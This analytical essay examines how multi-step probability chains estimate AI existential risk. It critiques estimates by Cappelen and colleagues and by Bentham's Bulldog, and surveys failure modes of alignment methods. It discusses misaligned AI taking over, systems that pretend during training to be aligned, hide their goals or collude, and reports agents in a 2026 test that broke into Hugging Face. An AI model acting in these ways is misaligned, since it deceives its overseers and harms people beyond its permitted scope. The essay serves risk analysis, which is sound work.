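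In a response to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they agree to add the world of many competing AI systems as a fifth way to survive. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list. This comparison assumes that we understand the survival of powerful AI about as well as we understand parties, which people have had far more chances to observe. And if the ways to survive missing from the list had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, that would be enough to lower the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk from 6.25% to 5%.

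### What correlated failures do to the result

Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity's prospects depend partly on whether the weaknesses in the four protections are independent. They describe the challenges to each protection as structurally independent, but concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI system in conflict with humanity is harder to align and to control.

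Suppose each of the four protections, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the risk that all four fail is 6.25%. If a hidden cause links them as strongly as one linked the six premises in the earlier example, the risk is 20.6%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is 50%, because the protections either all fail or all hold.

Grossi finds a specific reason for the failures of alignment and oversight to go together. People would probably use AI to supervise AI, and those methods work only if the supervising AI is aligned. He divides oversight equally into methods that depend on alignment and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second half remains, so he lowers oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25% and gets

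0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

This is 1.5 times the original risk (he calls it an increase of roughly 33%). He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and so is also unavailable once a ban has failed. If the three kinds are equal and only one is still available, the risk is 10.4%.

Cappelen and colleagues define the oversight probability as conditional on alignment having failed, so Grossi's correction is right only for someone whose 50% estimate ignored the loss of AI supervisors. His calculations are more useful as a warning about using 50% to express ignorance, because the result then depends on how the estimator divides the possibilities.

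A protection that fails can also weaken another. In Grossi's example, a frightening accident leads governments to try to ban AI research and funding dries up, but somebody eventually builds a powerful system anyway. By then, safety research has fallen behind, and oversight is less likely to work than if nobody had attempted the ban. The premise "the ban failed" covers both this future and one in which no government tried, so the probability that oversight works depends on which of the two occurred.

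The dependence can run the other way too. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In this story, a failure of oversight in 2030 might have led to a ban. If that were the usual pattern, oversight and bans would tend not to fail together, and the risk would be lower than independence implies.

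### When the two chains don't add up

The chances of catastrophe and survival must add to 100%, but the products of two chains often won't. Before looking for a mistake, an estimator should check that both chains concern the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and include destruction through human misuse of AI. They also exclude futures in which AI holds political power but leaves people considerable freedom in their own lives, some of which Carlsmith might count as disempowerment. His 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are therefore estimates of different outcomes over different periods, even though the figures are close.

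She should then ask whether each product is a lower bound, like Carlsmith's, or an upper bound, like the one from the four ways to survive.

| The conditions in both chains are | The two products should total |
|---|---|
| enough for the outcome, but not all required | at most 100% |
| required, but not enough | at least 100% |
| both required and enough | exactly 100% |

Soares offered his three conditions as requirements. If they are required, the chance of survival is at most 22.5% and the risk is at least 77.5%. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's lower bound of 5.1%, but it makes that bound almost useless, because somebody who believes both chains should report at least 77.5%. Carlsmith adds only a point or two for excluded routes, so he has to either reject one of Soares's probabilities or deny that survival requires all three conditions, and he does the latter.

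Suppose instead that the estimator thinks the three conditions would be enough for survival but aren't all required. The two products then total 27.6%, and neither chain covers the remaining 72.4% of futures. She has to estimate the risk in those futures directly. If 10% of them end in catastrophe, the total risk is 12.3%, and if half do, it is 41.3%. Rescaling the two products to add up to 100% would give a risk of 18.5%, but that assumes the uncovered futures end in catastrophe as often as the covered ones, which she has no reason to think. Her answer therefore depends more on her estimate for the uncovered futures, such as one with dangerous AI, ten years to prepare and a fairly easy alignment problem, than on any number in either chain.

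When the lower bound on the risk is higher than the upper bound, however, futures that neither chain covers can't explain the conflict. Dung recommends looking for such conflicts, since they prove that at least one estimate is wrong. If an estimator's premises for catastrophe multiply to 15% and her four ways of surviving give a risk of 6.25% for the same outcome and period, she should look for futures that the first chain counts as catastrophe and the second counts as survival. She may have expected a ban to fail when she considered the incentives to build AI, but given it a 50% chance of success when she considered ways to survive. Once she has settled on one estimate of the ban's chances, she should use it in both chains.

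The absence of a conflict is much weaker evidence, because Dung's bounds allow for missing scenarios but not for inaccurate probabilities. If each of the four protections really has a 90% chance of failing and the estimator writes 50%, her "upper bound" of 6.25% is less than a tenth of the true risk. That bound may still agree with a catastrophe chain that uses the same middling numbers.

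## Judging one estimate from start to finish: the 2.6% case

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. The book came out on 16 September 2025, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog then reviewed it and multiplied five probabilities to estimate a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the blogger had fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms uses figures from a correction to the review dated 20 January 2026, so his reply probably appeared that month or later.

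### The five premises

The blogger lists five things that could prevent the catastrophe and gives each a probability. The table turns them into premises that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen.

| Premise | Probability, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build superintelligent agents. | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training doesn't align them. | 30% | 27% |
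| 3. More sophisticated alignment methods don't work either. | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. No near miss leads people to shut the AI down. | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. | 80% | 2.6% |

He notes under the list that each number assumes the other safeguards have failed, so he is using the chain rule. He originally gave the last premise 70%, for a total of 2.3%, and raised that figure after learning that an advanced AI model could probably run on a personal computer. His numbers aren't perfectly consistent, because later in the review he gives "around coinflip odds" that warnings would lead to a ban, and using 50% for the fourth premise would make the total 3.2%.

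The estimate has no deadline. When Harms asked about the first premise, the blogger said he meant any time up to the very distant future, whereas Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. The 2.6% excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI. The blogger puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

His reasons for the second premise are that developers can reward good behaviour in many situations, that existing models seem friendly, and that the reasoning they write out before answering shows no plans for a takeover. If ordinary training fails, he expects researchers to read AI systems' internal workings, build lie detectors for them and get help from AI. He also expects a misaligned AI to try something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and thinks people would react as they did to Chernobyl. He doubts that intelligence alone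 is enough to defeat humanity, since there may be no cheap technology that could kill everyone.

He anticipates the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy in a footnote. He agrees that people can make this mistake but says he has conditioned on the earlier failures. In Silver's case, he argues, a candidate who has survived three stages of a campaign will very likely survive the rest, but a misaligned AI that has given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

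### Which of Harms's charges hold up

Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he finds that this estimate has all three faults he takes from Yudkowsky: updating too little on earlier premises, ignoring alternative routes and choosing middling probabilities.

He has good evidence for the first. The blogger expects later alignment work to succeed partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want, and can train it in many environments. But the second premise already supposes that this kind of training has failed. The fifth and last premise has a similar problem. The blogger suggests that an AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide, but people noticing them would be the sort of warning the fourth premise covers. By the fifth, the estimator has to suppose that no such warning led people to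 stop the AI.

Without the repeated reasons, the blogger can still point out that lie detectors, better tools for reading an AI's internal workings and AI research assistants could all help after ordinary training has failed. Harms doubts that people could trust alignment research done by a misaligned AI, or check it well enough, since a plan that is 90% sound may still fail. His objections are good reasons to go above 30% for the third premise, but he doesn't give his own estimate.

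Harms suggests merging the second and third premises. The blogger's numbers imply a 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% chance that at least one alignment method works. Merging is a useful check because someone who accepts 70% for ordinary training and 70% for a later rescue may hesitate at a combined 91%. He points out that researchers would have to find the solution in time, and developers would have to use it in every AI that matters, even if it made their products worse or slowed them down in a race. If the blogger estimated the combined chance directly at 80%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 5.8%.

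The blogger also considers a ban in two places, as one reason people may never build superintelligence and as the response he expects to a serious warning. This isn't necessarily double counting. In a paraphrase of the list that he and Harms agreed on, the first premise can cover a permanent global ban, while the fourth covers a halt that slows development until researchers solve alignment. But the same political reasons for expecting a ban shouldn't raise both probabilities without some adjustment.

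Harms is partly right about alternative routes. He mentions misuse, but the blogger estimates that separately. A better example is a world in which most superintelligent systems are aligned but a single rogue one holds humanity hostage with a weapon. Under the agreed paraphrase, ordinary training succeeds if the "large majority" of such AIs are aligned, so this world counts as safe on the list. On the blogger's numbers, 63% of all futures end well at that point. If 4% of those futures ended in catastrophe because of the misaligned minority, the total would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%. Harms also mentions people gradually losing power to AI through economic competition, which could happen without any system attacking them.

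The list may also leave out ways to survive. The blogger considered adding another number for safeguards he hadn't thought of, which would have lowered the total, but decided against it. His 2.6% is therefore neither a lower bound nor an upper bound on the risk.

The weakest objection is that the probabilities are too close to 50%. The five numbers range from 30% to 90%, and both alignment premises are at 30%. A bias towards 50% would have made those two too high, so correcting for it would lower the estimate.

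### The outside view on each step

The blogger worries that several people he respects give much higher estimates than his. Toby Ord gives about 10%, Carl Shulman 20%, and Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander about a third. He answers that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves plenty of room for doubt at several steps, so the total should still come out near his own estimate.

Taking an outside view means judging a question by similar cases or by what other people think, instead of by the details of the case. Harms calls it a "nonsense move" to take an outside view on each step. He imagines dividing the next hundred years into one premise per year and asking whether humanity survives superintelligence in each. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. Using 99% for every year gives a 37% chance of surviving the century,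 or a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

In a footnote, the blogger imagines somebody who finds the details too hard and gives each of the blogger's five steps 50%, which gives 1 in 32, or 3.1%. But Harms would prefer a list with only two premises, that people build superintelligence and that it goes badly, and 50% for each of those gives 25%. Somebody who knows too little to judge the separate premises shouldn't be able to cut the estimated risk by a factor of eight by choosing the longer list.

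Other people's opinions should enter the calculation as total estimates. If the blogger gave 90% weight to his own 2.6% and 10% to Lifland's one in three, his estimate would be 5.7%. Elsewhere in the review, he similarly observes that someone whose estimate is 1% will usually have to raise it if they give even a little weight to an estimate of 30%.

In the blogger's defence, he gave specific reasons for each of his five numbers, so the 2.6% doesn't come from the remark about the outside view. A reader of Harms's essay also questioned its claim that the blogger was more extreme than the average expert, citing a survey of thousands of AI experts with a median of 5% and forecasters who put the risk below 1%. The claim is literally true if the average is 5%, but the gap between 2.6% and 5% is small when estimates range from far below 1% to nearly 100%.

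### The best answers to Harms

Harms devotes much of his essay to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare an AI's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. He thinks RLHF teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear, and he doubts that developers will use it much to build superintelligence. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that the blogger was using "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms added a note conceding that, if so, much of that part of his essay may fail.

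This is an important concession, because the blogger's 70% for ordinary training reduces the risk more than any of his other numbers if his premises are taken in order. In the comments under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the critic argued that Harms has to show that the best current methods are likely to fail, not just that an older one has problems. Harms had also asked whether Anthropic's AI model Claude has the correct position on population ethics. The critic answered that a safe AI has to act well in the role people give it and avoid irreversible mistakes, but doesn't have to solve all of ethics. Harms agreed that perfection isn't necessary, but said he would want a higher standard for an AI that might end up with a lot of power.

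His attack on the fourth premise has a different weakness. He lists five things that must go right for a warning to save humanity: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite to stop it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He multiplies the probabilities, as the blogger does, and says that an 80% chance of each gives only about a one in three chance overall, far below the blogger's 60%.

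This is the kind of calculation he criticizes elsewhere in the essay. Each 80% is a round number chosen for illustration, and the conditions are strongly connected, because people must have noticed an AI for it to frighten the world's governments into uniting. The ban also doesn't have to be permanent if researchers use the time to solve alignment. Even if Harms is right about the one in three, the total rises only to 4.4%.

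He also objects that the blogger's argument requires an AI that is both strong enough to count as superintelligent and weak enough for people to catch. But premises in a chain don't have to follow the order of events. The near miss could involve an earlier, weaker system, as the blogger describes, and the halt could then delay superintelligence instead of preventing it forever.

Harms is more convincing when he says that a ban shouldn't count against the book. Its title is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and the book calls for people to stop. If people built superintelligence and ignored every warning, the blogger's remaining numbers would give a 7.2% chance of catastrophe (30% × 30% × 80%). Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that people build superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. The 7.2% figure is above that threshold,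 but including the blogger's 60% chance of a halt lowers it to 2.9%. Both figures are far below Yudkowsky's, which Harms guesses is about 99% if people build a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment.

### How much correlation could change the total

The blogger meant each of his numbers to be conditional, so he did not combine them as if they were independent, as a reader of the original review thought he had. He may still have underestimated how much the failure of ordinary training should lower his hopes for later work.

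Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, ordinary training has a 70% chance of failing, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. Overall, ordinary training then has a 30% chance of failing, the same as the blogger's number. Suppose later methods have the same chances of failing in each case, so that they also have a 30% chance of failing overall. If ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 33% to 78%, which raises the chance that later methods fail from 30% to 57%. If the blogger's 30% for later work doesn't already include this effect, it should be nearly twice as high.

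The effect on the fourth premise could be positive or negative. If alignment is hard because AI systems are good at hiding their goals, there will be fewer warnings and a halt is less likely. If misaligned systems behave alarmingly in public, people are more likely to stop them, and the correlation is negative. The table shows the total risk for several values of the two premises, keeping the blogger's 90%, 30% and 80% for the others. For those two premises, all values except his own 30% and 40% are illustrative.

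| Chance that later alignment work fails | 20% chance of no halt | 40% chance of no halt | 60% chance of no halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 7.8% |

If hard alignment makes both later premises more likely, the total could triple to 7.8%. If alarming behaviour makes a halt much more likely and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1.3%. If hard alignment doubles the chance that later work fails and alarming behaviour halves the chance of no halt, the changes cancel and the total stays at 2.6%.

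Accounting for correlation among the later premises can raise the blogger's estimate from 2.6% to 27% at most. His numbers imply a 27% chance that superintelligence is built and ordinary training fails to align it, so the risk would be 27% even if everything after that were certain to go wrong. To bring him to near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares have to persuade him that ordinary training will probably fail.

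### Do alignment methods fail together?

Whether later work could rescue a failed first attempt depends partly on whether the methods share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this for seven methods. They start from defence in depth, the idea of using several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. As with the four ways to survive, this helps much less if the protections tend to fail together.

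For each method, Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that might defeat it:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, such as weaker performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
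- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Systems carry what they learned in alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of the seven they think could defeat each method, and how many they mark as unclear.

| Method | How it works | Could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People's ratings steer the AI's training | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
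| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |

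The top three methods, which are the easiest to add to current training, share five weaknesses. If ordinary training relies on one of them and later work relies on another, the probability of the blogger's third premise should be well above 30%. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose an AI that pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering doesn't depend on people being able to judge an AI's answers. The only weakness that Dung and Mai mark for both is dangerous behaviour in new situations, which could defeat every method on the list except Scientist AI.

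The reason ordinary training failed therefore determines how strongly its failure counts against later work. If human raters couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, representation engineering could still work. If the AI behaved well in training and differently elsewhere, nearly every other method is in doubt too. Scientist AI might avoid the problem, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform much worse than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

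Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no experiments. They count a condition against a method if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, whether 5% or 95%, so nobody can calculate a correlation from these counts. Some of the marks are also debatable. Dung and Mai write that AIs trained by iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, yet their summary table marks the method as free of both problems. The paper supports raising the probability of the third premise if later work resembles current training, but it can't establish that 60% is right.

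### Warnings in 2026

Events in 2026 bear on the fourth premise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of a new model. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, the Associated Press reported. So alarming behaviour can come well before a takeover, as the blogger expected, and companies sometimes pause, but no government imposed a halt. These events are only weak evidence against his 60%, because he had worse ones in mind. He told Harms that the smallest sufficient warning might be an AI's first murder or a long-running criminal enterprise.

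An estimator might agree with the blogger about ordinary training, but accept that he counted some reasons twice and be less hopeful about governments. She might then put the third and fourth premises at 50% each, which gives a total of 5.4%. If she adds a 2% chance that a rogue minority causes catastrophe in futures where most AIs are aligned, the total rises to 6.7%. If she also thought ordinary training had a 70% chance of failing, the five premises would give 12.6% without the rogue-minority risk.
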